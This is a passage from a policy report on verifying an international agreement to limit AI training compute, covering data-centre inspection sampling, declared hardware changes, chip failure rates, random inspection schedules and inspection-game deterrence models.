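Now suppose that 512 of the 102,400 chips are missing. The bracketed terms are 0.00583 and 102,144.5, which gives 595.9. Inspectors need to check 596 chips, ten times as many items as in the first case but only 0.6% of the chips.

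In both cases the answer is close to three divided by the altered share. The 40 pods are 5% of the site, and 3 ÷ 0.05 is 60. The 512 chips are 0.5%, and 3 ÷ 0.005 is 600. So a large site doesn't need a much larger sample than a small one if the same share of it is in breach. Small violations are expensive to find, though, as the sample sizes for 95% detection show:

| Rewired pods among 800 | Pods to check |
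|---|---|
| 100 | 23 |
| 40 | 57 |
| 20 | 110 |
| 5 | 360 |
| 1 | 760 |

The illustrative detection goal for a run of 10^25 FLOP was 20 rewired pods across all 40 sites. If a cheat rewires all 20 at one site and inspectors choose that site, checking 110 pods gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the cheat rewires one pod at each of 20 sites, checking 110 pods at one of those sites gives only a 14% chance of finding the rewired one. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to sample about 4,450 of the 32,000 pods across the 40 sites. When violations are spread this thinly, cameras and traffic records are probably a better use of resources than more visits.

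The calculation for 596 chips works however the cheat has distributed the missing chips, but only if inspectors pick each chip separately at random. Those 596 chips would be scattered over about 420 pods, and it would be much quicker to check all 640 chips in five pods. But if the 512 missing chips all came from four pods, a random choice of five pods would include any of those four only 2.5% of the time.

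Inspectors need two lists to pick from, the register of declared chips and a list of places in the building. To find missing chips, they pick chips from the register and ask to see them. Undeclared chips won't appear in any sample from the register, however large, so inspectors look for those by picking places in the building, including storerooms, and checking the register for any chips they find there.

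### When inspectors overlook what they are looking at

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who checks an altered item always recognises it, but inspectors might miss a well-hidden cable or a copied serial number. If they recognise a rewired pod only half the time, their 57 checks have a 77% chance of finding at least one of the 40, rather than 95%. They would need 115 checks to get back to 95%. Dividing the original sample size by the chance of recognition gives roughly the number of checks needed.

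The rule stops working when the test is very poor. If inspectors recognise only one in 20 of the rewired pods they check, they will miss all 40 about 13% of the time, even if they check the whole site. The rule also assumes that each check is an independent chance to detect rewiring. A forgery that fools an inspector once may fool the same inspector every time, and then more checks would not help. Inspectors should therefore examine some of the sample more slowly and thoroughly, by opening the server and testing the chip.

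### Why the inspector draws the sample

If the operator chose the 57 pods, it would pick them from the 760 that comply. Letting the operator learn the inspector's choice in advance is nearly as bad. A random sample of 57 pods contains about three of the 40 rewired ones on average, so a cheating operator with the list and a few hours to spare would only have to repair those three. Likewise, the sample of 596 chips includes about three of the missing ones, and the operator could borrow three from another site.

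Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive and after everyone has stopped moving equipment, even if the date of the visit was also random. The operator may worry that inspectors will claim to choose at random but pick the racks with the most valuable secrets. To address this, each side can write down a secret number before either reveals its own. The two numbers together then determine the draw, so neither side can control the result.

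### Shavit's proposal to sample chips

Shavit made an early case for inspecting a random sample of AI chips to catch forbidden training runs rather than missing chips. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, at random moments about ten days apart on average. Inspectors would check a sampled chip's serial number, read its stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The operator would then have to produce records of the training run behind each fingerprint, in a form that kept the details confidential. A large run uses many chips, so inspectors need to find only one of them to detect the run.

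His formula resembles the one for missing chips but allows for imperfect recognition, because a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having saved a fingerprint within 30 days. He calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the example site, inspectors would need 771 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 30 times smaller, would require 24,300 samples a year. Strictly, these figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before the run reached the limit isn't incriminating.

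Shavit also estimated the work for the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the world's stock is about twice as large, at 20.2 million, which on Shavit's other assumptions would raise the number to about 470 inspectors, still a modest agency. But at that rate, the 596 checks at the example site would take a team of 20 about a week and a half, though simply reading identifiers would be faster.

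The sampling arithmetic is usable now, but the fingerprints aren't, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging is one to five years away. Shavit also suggests removing the storage from sampled servers and taking them to a neutral site, so that inspectors needn't enter the data centre. Inspectors could check a chip's identity this way but not an interconnect limit, because unplugging the server removes the wiring they need to see. Methods of checking how chips are connected are outside the scope of Shavit's paper.

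### Whether such inspections are possible now

Scher and Thiergart call physical inspection of declared data centres technically feasible today, which agrees with the "currently deployable" rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Brundage and colleagues have doubts about their highest level of audit, which includes short-notice inspections, but these doubts need not conflict with the feasibility claim because the two are mostly about different things.

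The first claim is about visits at which inspectors count chips, check identifiers and look for tampering, while Brundage and colleagues rate an audit of a whole company, including its models, its security and how it makes decisions. At the highest level, several independent teams would work continuously with full access to the organisation, interviewing staff at short notice and offering rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Cryptographic records would cover the company's entire infrastructure. The audit should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, and might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues think it could be ready by late 2027 if large investments begin soon, but they call that date uncertain. They don't single out the short-notice visits as the obstacle, and the cryptographic tools look much further from ready.

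Both claims address whether inspectors could trust what they found if a government were trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues want their highest level to withstand such deception, and they mention checking an agreement between the United States and China as a possible use. Scher and Thiergart assume a similar opponent, a state that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They think inspectors could be counting chips within a year, but that the measures to make the count hard to fake would take longer, with up to five years for tamper-evident chips. On this point they are closer to Brundage and colleagues than "feasible today" suggests.

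Their estimates, most of which they hold with low confidence, also assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The "currently deployable" rating is also doubtful because the category is meant for methods with working prototypes or systems already in use, and the working systems for physical inspection are nuclear ones. A trial at one willing data centre would test the rating better than another literature review. The organisers could secretly rewire 40 pods, or the same share of a smaller site, and see how many the inspectors recognise.

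## Inspections after the hardware is changed

A reconfiguration-triggered inspection begins when the operator announces a change to the hardware. If the operator of the example site replaces the chips in 20 pods, 2,560 lines of the register become wrong, and inspectors have to check the new entries before both sides amend the baseline.

Arms control has long used such announcements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that countries promised in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to notify each other when they replaced their largest warships.

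### How the inspection works

Before upgrading 20 pods, the operator sends a notice that lists the seals it will break, the parts that will leave and arrive, and how the pods will look afterwards. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval before any chips moved, and inspectors could watch. In an emergency that threatened safety or security, the operator could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable, and the treaty body would then check the report.

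Before anyone breaks a seal, inspectors check that it is intact and that its number matches the baseline. Without this check, an operator could destroy evidence of earlier tampering by announcing a repair and cutting the seal.

While the pods are open, inspectors stay in the room or watch through cameras. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest making video harder to fake by keeping each camera in view of another and having the inspector ask staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code. They still rate video as less effective than a visit, because software can now generate a false live feed.

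The inspectors then check the altered pods. At one minute per identifier, a team of 20 would take just over two hours to read all 2,560, so they can check every new chip rather than a sample. They also count the old chips as they leave, trace the cables and send test data through the limiters. They then fit new seals, record their numbers, and sign an amended baseline with the operator. Both sides should also keep the old baseline, because a later dispute may be about how the pods looked before the upgrade.

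### How often chips fail

This procedure is reasonable for an upgrade, but chips also break. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty chips caused 148 and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. (The paper gives the share for faulty chips as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably a misprint.) Together, these faults caused about four interruptions a day. At the same rate, the example site, which has 6.25 times as many chips, would have about 25 a day.

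More recent data from Meta are better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. At that rate, the example site would have 29 interruptions a day if each server held eight chips. Faulty chips and high-bandwidth memory caused 30% of Meta's interruptions, which would be about nine of the 29.

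However, Salpekar and colleagues also report one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or 80 a day, which is nearly three times what their rate per server implies. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, cites an intermediate estimate of about one failure every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, for 100,000 chips.

An interruption doesn't always require replacing a chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a report that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and a study of 256 chips in which restarts could resolve 73% of failures. Some memory errors, for example, affect only a small part of the memory, which the chip can stop using. If restarts resolve the same shares of faults in chips and memory, between two and seven of the nine daily interruptions would need a reset, a repair or a replacement.

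Actual replacements may be rarer still. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, the example site would replace 1.3 chips a day. But that rate is based on about five replacements a year, and the machine, described in *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), runs a mix of scientific and AI work that may strain the chips less than constant training. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher rate from IBM, where 2–5% of hardware failed each month and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If those percentages refer to servers, the example site would have 9 to 21 failures a day.

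The example site might therefore need between about one and 25 repairs a day. Even at the lowest rate, inspectors could not visit after every repair. If all 40 declared sites were this size, they would replace about 50 chips a day at that rate, or 18,000 a year, whereas New START allowed 18 inspections a year. At the highest rate, they would need about 1,000 repairs a day.

Long notice periods would also be expensive. If the operator had to wait 14 days before fetching each replacement, 25 failures a day would leave about 350 servers idle at any time, nearly 3% of the site.

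### Grading the changes

An agreement needs to reserve visits for changes that could hide a serious violation. It should grade changes by what a cheat could gain by lying about them, rather than by how much work they involve. Replacing all the fans in a pod takes hours but gives a cheat nothing, while plugging in one cable takes a minute and could connect two pods.

The following list is only an illustration, since nobody has tried such a scheme on AI chips.

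| Check | Changes | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry only | Replacing a failed chip with a sealed spare of the same type; replacing a fan or power supply | Same day |
| Check at the next visit | Moving servers within a pod; rerouting cables inside a pod; adding storage | 14 days, or same day if urgent |
| Inspector before the pod restarts | Installing a new type of chip; adding chips to a pod; replacing a limiter; running any new cable out of a pod | 14 days, with approval |

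For changes that need only a log entry, the operator's staff would fit new seals on camera, using numbered seals left by inspectors. Changes that require an inspector will sometimes be urgent. If a limiter fails, for instance, its pod can't serve users until someone replaces it. The operator could avoid waiting for an inspector by having a spare limiter for each pod approved and sealed in advance.

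An operator could also misuse the log by reporting working chips as failed and selling them. Suppose it diverts 512 chips in a year this way. If the site really replaces 1.3 chips a day, or about 460 a year, the reported failures would more than double, and inspectors would notice. If it replaces 25 a day, or about 9,300 a year, the 512 would raise the total by less than 6%, which could easily be normal variation. The parties should therefore measure failure rates at a few closely observed sites before they decide how much to rely on the log.

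### Making repairs easier to check

The operator could save up repairs and do them all in one weekly window. At 1.3 failures a day, technicians would open about nine pods a week. At 25 a day, they would open about 160, so each pod would be opened every five weeks on average, and an intact seal would prove very little. Even at the highest rate, an average of only about 90 servers, or 0.7% of the site, would be idle while waiting for the window. But 40 sites would still have 2,080 windows a year, so inspectors would have to watch most of them by video.

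A limit on open pods would make the video easier to follow. If the operator could open only ten pods at a time, for an hour each, it could still finish 160 pods in 16 hours. The operator should keep each pod switched off while it is open, so that nobody can use it for training over a temporary cable. Someone could still leave a cable behind, so the inspector should ask to see the cabling before staff close the cabinet.

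Operators could also open pods less often. Salpekar and colleagues describe keeping a few chips on standby, so that a job can switch to them when others fail. Under an interconnect limit, the standby chips would have to be in the same pod, because the connection to chips elsewhere is slow. One extra server per pod would add 6% to the number of chips, and the extra chips would count towards the site's limit. At nine failures a day across the site, each pod would have a failure about every 90 days, so one standby server would often last until a quarterly visit.

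When technicians replace a chip, the new one should come from a sealed stock that inspectors have already checked. This avoids the 14-day wait. The stock needs to be small, because spare chips can also train models. A stock of 128, enough for one pod, would last more than three months at 1.3 replacements a day but only five days at 25 a day.

The failed chips need as much attention as the new ones. The draft treaty would forbid operators to destroy chips without oversight or to salvage or sell their parts without permission. The operator of the example site would therefore keep failed chips in a sealed store until inspectors could collect them. Over three months, the store would receive about 115 chips at the lowest rate and 2,300 at the highest.

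Inspectors also need to check that these are the right chips. US prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and using a chip's secret key to confirm its identity when the serial number isn't enough. Neither test works on a dead chip, so a cheat could sell a working chip, report it as failed and hand over a broken one with a copied serial number. To catch this, inspectors might send a random sample of failed chips to the manufacturer, which could compare them with its production records.

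### Brief high-bandwidth periods for loading models

Some exceptions to the rules would be routine. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests periodically switching a pod to high bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors would check the switch during visits and watch it through cameras between visits. Scher and Thiergart leave the details to future work.

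At the normal 400 Gb/s, the 810 GB model could load in about 16 seconds. If all 800 pods at the example site used the exception once every 48 hours, there would be 400 loading periods a day. Inspectors couldn't attend them, so the limiters would have to record them automatically.

The loading periods also have to be short, because a cheat could use them to exchange training results between pods. An hour in every 48 is 2% of the time, so it would allow a cheat more training than the limit does, since the limit is supposed to slow training to about 1% of its normal speed. A period of a minute or so would be much less useful to a cheat. A pod training at Llama's pace would complete about 28,000 steps in the 48 hours between exchanges, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo test on two servers, and the copies of the model might drift too far apart for averaging to work well.

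Raising the limit only for incoming data would be safer still. Loading a model requires a lot of incoming data, but a pod in a training run also has to send its results out. Scher and Thiergart already suggest separate limits for each direction in normal operation. If the outgoing limit stayed at 1 Mb/s throughout, a cheat would gain little from the loading period. Even with the heavy compression used for *Covenant-72B*, the changes to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would come to about 11 GB and take about 25 hours to leave the pod. One drawback is that ordinary network software constantly sends back acknowledgements, so the operator would need equipment designed for one-way transfers, like that used in high-security networks.

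For each loading period, the record should include the pod, the start and end times, the amount of data moved in each direction and a fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, which inspectors could use to tell whether the file has changed since the last load without seeing what is in it. A pod that serves users will usually load the same model again, while a pod in a training run needs a different version each time, because the model has changed. An operator might claim that changing fingerprints come from frequent updates, but under an agreement to stop training large new models, updates should be rare enough for inspectors to ask about each one.

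Inspectors can trust the fingerprints only if they can trust the device that calculates them. If the operator's own software calculates them, a dishonest operator can report the same fingerprint every time. Harack and colleagues propose fitting special hardware to a pod's networking equipment, which would commit the operator to a record of the data without showing the data to inspectors. They call the capabilities of such a system speculative because nobody has built one.

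A simpler option is to keep the models on storage inside the pod. The operator could then reload them without the external connection and would need high bandwidth only to bring in a new model. That might happen a few times a year, so inspectors could treat each occasion as a declared change and check it at their next visit.

### Nuclear precedents

The IAEA has inspected changes to nuclear sites for decades. States must give it design information about each nuclear facility and tell it in advance about changes that affect its inspections. Inspectors visit the facility and compare it with this information, a process the IAEA calls design information verification. They can repeat this throughout the facility's life, because an owner might add a pipe or a room years after the first check.

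Refuelling a nuclear reactor is a closer parallel to opening a sealed pod. Most power reactors shut down every one to two years so that the operator can replace some of the fuel. While the reactor is open, inspectors count the fuel assemblies and check their identification numbers. After the operator closes it, the inspectors can seal it so that nobody can remove fuel unnoticed before the next shutdown. The inspection adds little disruption because the reactor has to stop anyway. The same would be true of an inspection during a planned upgrade at a data centre.

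But data centres need repairs far more often than most reactors need fuel, so the CANDU reactor may be a better model for routine work. Its operators replace small bundles of fuel while it runs, often daily. The IAEA installs radiation detectors that count the bundles as they leave the core, and inspectors review the data later instead of attending each time. The equivalent for AI chips would be to count them as they pass through the jointly monitored entrances that Scher and Thiergart propose. Chips are harder to count in one respect, because a chip in a toolbox doesn't give off radiation that detectors can pick up, as spent fuel does.

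Parties can disagree about whether a change had the agreed result, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The treaty allowed each side to convert a weapon so that it no longer counted towards the limits, for example by making a bomber unable to carry nuclear arms. Eight of the 18 annual inspections could cover converted and eliminated weapons. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine missile launchers, but in 2018 Russia said it couldn't confirm that these were now incapable of nuclear use. The United States insisted that it had complied.

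The inspectors could see that the Americans had altered the weapons, but the two governments disagreed about whether the alterations were enough. The same argument could easily arise over a pod that an operator has converted from training to serving users. Scher and Thiergart say that an interconnect limit in the networking equipment is easy to reverse, which they count as both an advantage and a weakness. The agreement should therefore describe the required result of each common conversion in detail, including which parts the operator must remove and how inspectors will test what remains.

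### Changes that nobody declares

An operator who secretly runs a cable between two pods won't send a notice, so inspectors have to look for such changes during random inspections. Declared repairs can also hide undeclared changes, because people then have a good reason to be in the corridor with tools and broken seals, and one of them could alter the pod next door. Cameras should therefore cover the surrounding area as well as the open pod.

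A duty to declare hardware changes makes cheating riskier, because an undeclared change is itself a violation. An inspector who found an undeclared fast cable between two pods would not have to show that someone had used it for forbidden training, which the operator could deny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation, even if nobody had proved that the party was breaking the main rules.

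Logging repairs also makes other inspections more useful. At 25 repairs a day, the example site would differ from its original baseline in about 2,300 places after three months. If the operator has logged every repair, inspectors can set those differences aside and concentrate on any that aren't in the log. Honest staff will sometimes forget to log a repair, so the agreement should allow a day or two for corrections, provided that the operator makes them before inspectors announce a visit.

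A dispute with Iran shows how a state can contest a duty to declare. In 2009 Iran revealed that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to report the plant earlier, and it didn't need to show that anyone had enriched uranium there. Iran replied that it had suspended the rule on early notice in 2007. The IAEA didn't accept that a state could suspend the rule alone, but the argument gave Iran a legal defence. A hardware agreement should rule out this defence by stating that no party can suspend the duty to declare changes without the others' consent.

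## Random inspections and when to make them

An operator can also reverse an undeclared change before anyone sees it. Suppose inspectors visit the example site every 61 days, on dates the operator knows. After one visit, staff connect 20 pods with fast cables, then remove the cables 60 days later, just before the next visit. The inspectors find nothing, however carefully they look. The training run doesn't have to fit between two visits, because the operator can save the partly trained model and resume later. Twenty pods need 113 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so two 60-day gaps would be enough.

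Inspecting every 61 days takes six visits a year. If inspectors made six visits at random times instead, they would catch a single 60-day violation about 61% of the time.

### The chance of detection and the delay

That figure comes from a short calculation. Let λ be the average number of visits a year to one site, T the length of the violation in years, and q the chance that a visit finds a violation in progress. Assume a visit is equally likely at any moment, whatever has happened before.

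Divide T into n short intervals. The chance of a visit in one interval is λT/n, and the chance of a visit that finds the violation is λqT/n. The cheat therefore gets through all n intervals with probability (1 − λqT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λqT), so

detection probability = 1 − e^(−λqT).

If the violation continues until someone finds it, the average wait is

mean detection delay = 1/(λq).

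At the example site, inspectors who check 110 of the 800 pods have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 rewired pods, so q is 0.95. With six visits a year and a violation lasting 60 days, λqT is 6 × 0.95 × 60/365, or 0.937, and the detection probability is 61%. A 90% detection probability requires a λqT of 2.303, or about 15 visits a year.

| Visits a year | 23-day violation | 60-day violation | 90-day violation | Mean delay |
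|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 61% | 75% | 64 days |
| 12 | 51% | 85% | 94% | 32 days |
| 15 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 26 days |
| 24 | 76% | 98% | over 99% | 16 days |

Random visits work best against violations that last for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. A run on 20 linked pods with 2,560 chips fits that description, but 100 linked pods could finish the same run in 23 days. With 24 random visits a year, inspectors would miss the shorter run 22% of the time, even if they were certain to recognise the violation on any visit made during it.

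The rates in the table are per site, so visiting all 40 declared sites six times a year would take 240 inspections. New START's quota of 18 inspections a year would allow an average of 0.45 visits per site. At that rate, inspectors would catch a 60-day violation at a given site only 7% of the time.

The cheat might instead rewire one pod at each of 20 sites, which would make the violation harder to find in a single visit. A visit to an affected site that checked 110 pods would have only a 14% chance of finding the rewired one. But if inspectors visited every site six times a year, they would make about 20 such visits in 60 days and have a 93% chance of finding at least one rewired pod.

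The formula contains only the product of λ and q, so inspectors can get the same result from a few thorough visits or many superficial ones. If q were 0.5, they would need 28 visits a year instead of 15 to reach 90%. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study of nuclear inspections for the European Commission, describes the same trade-off between the number of visits and the chance of missing a violation.

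### What an operator can learn from past visits

The calculation assumes that a visit today doesn't change the chance of a visit tomorrow. An operator could exploit a more even schedule, which administrators will be tempted to adopt. For example, if they draw one random date in each 61-day period and the visit falls on day 5, the operator knows that nobody will return for at least 56 days. A rule that inspectors must leave a site alone for 30 days after each visit would give the operator enough time for a run on 100 pods, which takes only 23 days.

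A fixed annual quota causes a similar problem, because an operator who has counted six visits by September can cheat safely until January. To avoid this, the agreement can fix the average number of visits and let the actual number vary. With an average of six, a site would have no visits in about one year in 400, and more than ten in about one year in 23. Across 40 sites, the total would usually be within about 30 of the expected 240, so the inspectorate could still plan its staffing.

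Inspectors may not be able to get into a plant at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time*, a book on the mathematics of scheduling inspections. They suggest that models with a fixed set of possible inspection times can take working days into account. Random inspection times for a data centre should still include nights and weekends, because with fast links between all 800 pods, the example site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2.8 days, which is less than a long weekend.

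### Notice time and lasting traces

A random date is of little use if the operator has time to undo a violation before the inspectors get in. Suppose the operator has four technicians, and each needs half an hour to remove the cables from a pod and put its limiter back. They can restore all 20 pods in two and a half hours.

With no notice, the chance that a visit during the violation detects it (q) is 0.95. After an hour's notice, 12 rewired pods remain and q is 0.83. After two hours, only four remain and q is 0.45, so six visits a year would catch a 60-day violation 36% of the time, compared with 61% with no notice. With three hours' notice, q is zero, so the visits would not catch the violation however many there were.

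The operator's warning time starts when it first learns of the visit, which may be well before the official announcement. If inspectors need visas or always stay at the same hotel, the operator may have a day's warning. Inspectors who live in the country and visit sites regularly for routine work would give less warning.

Some violations take longer to reverse. An operator that has sold 512 chips abroad can't get them back in three hours, so a day's notice would do little harm. Notice times should therefore depend on what the inspectors are checking, and should be shortest when they are checking for fast cables.

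The other remedy is to make violations leave traces. To connect a cable, someone has to break a seal, and restoring the pod doesn't repair the seal. Inspectors can then find evidence of the violation after it has ended, even on an announced visit. If the evidence lasts for a time S after the cheat removes the cables, the detection probability becomes

1 − e^(−λq(T + S)).

If the operator had to keep camera footage for 30 days, a 60-day violation would be detectable for 90 days. With six visits a year, this would raise the detection probability from 61% to 75%, provided that checking the footage is as effective as checking the pods. This is a good reason to design equipment for checking AI agreements to reveal tampering rather than to make it impossible, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues. But inspectors may find a trace only after the training run is over, when the operator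 already has the model. They would also have to compare broken seals with the repair log.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Inspectors hope to deter violations as well as find them. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a game-theory paper, counts inspections as a deterrent if an operator can expect to gain less by cheating than by complying.

Suppose that a cheat gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses P if inspectors catch it, while an operator that complies gains and loses nothing. If p is the detection probability, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pP. Cheating therefore stops paying once

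p ≥ G ÷ (G + P).

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a forbidden model but lose $9 billion in licences and contracts if caught. The required detection probability is 1/10. If the violation lasts 60 days and q is 0.95, achieving that probability takes about 0.7 visits a year, or one every 18 months.

A government might instead value the model at $1 billion and expect the only penalty to be a diplomatic dispute, which it counts as a $250 million loss. The required probability is then 1/1.25, or 80%, and inspectors would have to come more than ten times a year. This government is the more likely opponent in a treaty between major powers, because it is hard to punish a state as severely as a company can be punished by closing it down.

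The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught gets no benefit from the violation. That is reasonable if inspectors stop a training run halfway. If they arrive after it has finished, the operator may already have copied the model elsewhere and will keep the gain. Deterrence then requires p ≥ G ÷ P. For the company, the required probability rises only from 10% to 11%, but for the government it would be 400%, so no inspection schedule could deter it. The agreement would need a larger penalty, or inspectors would have to find the violation before the run ended.

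### Dresher's inspection game

So far the inspectors have chosen a rate and the operator has decided whether to cheat, but in practice each side will try to anticipate the other. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and Avenhaus and Krieger identify one by Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation as probably the first in the open literature. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or earth tremors, any of which could be a secret nuclear test.

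The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The operator can violate the agreement at most once, and an inspection in the same period always catches the violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the operator scores the opposite. The operator sees whether an inspection took place in the first period.

If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, the operator can safely cheat in the second. If the inspector saves it, the operator knows that an inspection is coming in the second period and complies then. The inspector's scores are therefore:

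| | Operator cheats in period 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Save the inspection | −1 | 0 |

Neither choice is safe if the operator can predict it. Let x be the probability of inspecting in the first period. The inspector's average score is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, against an operator who cheats at once, and −x against one who waits. The operator will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the best x makes the two scores equal. Setting 2x − 1 = −x gives x = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3.

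By the same reasoning, the operator cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector then catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9, and there is no violation with probability 4/9. So even the inspector's best strategy with one inspection leaves the operator ahead.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for any number of periods and inspections. If the year has twelve monthly periods and the scores stay the same, the inspector's average score is −0.85 with one inspection, −0.55 with three, −0.18 with six and −0.01 with nine. With six inspections, the chance of inspecting in January should be about 41%, slightly less than half, because it is worth saving some visits to keep the operator uncertain late in the year.

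Dresher's model assumes the operator cheats only once, while von Stengel's allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts in which the last one provides enough material for a bomb. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. This is useful because inspectors wouldn't know how many violations they had missed.

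### Announcing the strategy

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) studies an inspector who can openly announce a strategy, including how likely an inspection is. The operator isn't free to do the same, because after promising to comply it can't openly threaten to break the promise.

Maschler also dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. A caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because it shows the agreement has failed to prevent cheating. Suppose the inspector scores −0.5 for a caught violation and −1 for a missed one, and the operator still loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if not.

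Without an announcement, the inspector should again inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, but the operator now cheats in the first period with probability 2/3. The inspector would rather save the inspection if the operator seems likely to comply, and the operator can exploit this. Overall, a violation occurs with probability 7/9, and the inspector's average score is −2/3.

Now the inspector announces the probability of 1/3 and leaves the decision to a device that the operator can check, such as a roulette wheel. The operator expects the same gain from cheating at once as from waiting. If it seemed inclined to cheat, the inspector could raise the probability slightly to make waiting the better choice. In Maschler's solution, the operator therefore complies while an inspection remains and cheats only if the inspector has already used it, which happens one time in three. The inspector's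 average score improves to −1/3, while the operator's stays at 1/3.

The inspector announces the probability of a visit but not its date, and the announcement works only if the inspector sticks to it. If the inspector expects compliance and quietly skips the visit to save money, both sides are back in the first version of the game.

The remaining violations happen because the operator can see when the inspections have run out. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, an IAEA conference presentation, compare a fixed number of inspections with a fixed average number and conclude that a fixed number has no deterrent effect. They add that a fixed average may cost more. But in the two-period game, a penalty nine times the gain would reduce the chance of a violation to 1 in 11, so a fixed number of inspections with a severe penalty may still prevent most cheating. It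 can't prevent all of it, because there is always some chance that the inspection is used up early.

### How far to trust the models

*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), concludes that this kind of leadership by announcement applies naturally to inspections. It also connects the games to statistics. An inspector whose measurements don't match the operator's records has to decide whether the difference is an error or a theft, and a thief can choose an amount small enough to look like an error.

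The main difficulty is that nobody can measure what each side gains and loses, and the results depend on both. A government may not know what a forbidden model would be worth to its rival, and the rival may not know either. One option is to plan for the least favourable plausible case. If estimates of the penalty range from one to nine times the gain, the required detection probability ranges from 50% down to 10%. Inspectors would then plan for 50%, which requires between four and five visits a year if a violation lasts 60 days.

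Another option is to set deterrence aside and schedule inspections to find violations early. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish games about finding a violation as soon as possible from those about finding it before a deadline. If the aim is only to shorten the delay before discovery, and inspections raise no false alarms, the best schedule depends on technical quantities such as the number of visits and the chance of missing a violation. These are easier to agree on than a rival's motives, so the delay is probably a better basis than deterrence for setting the inspection rate in a treaty.

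The basic games also assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent operator. If each visit had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 240 visits a year would produce about five false alarms. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir add both false alarms and missed violations to a game in which the inspector loses more the longer a violation goes undetected. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) look for simple rules for inspectors who announce their procedures but may raise false alarms.

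False alarms weaken deterrence because an operator who may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that a compliant operator suffers the penalty during the same period, the condition becomes

p ≥ (G + fP) ÷ (G + P).

With a penalty nine times the gain and a false-alarm probability f of 10%, the required detection probability p rises from 10% to 19%. A larger penalty can't solve this, because p must always exceed f. The parties therefore need a way to check an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty.

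A detected violation may also go unpunished, because governments may decide that they need the other side's cooperation on something else. If the penalty follows only one time in ten, P in the deterrence condition falls to a tenth of its value. For a penalty nine times the gain, this raises the required detection probability from 10% to 53%. Governments that want to save money on inspections by threatening severe penalties should first consider whether the threat would be believed.

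There is also little evidence from practice. Nuclear inspections have prompted many of these games, but Avenhaus and Krieger say that serious applications of game theory are still rare, and that they found no real applications of the customs and smuggler games in the open literature. The models are useful for finding mistakes in a schedule, such as a quota that runs out, but nobody has tested their numerical predictions on AI hardware.

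### Random and unannounced inspections at nuclear sites

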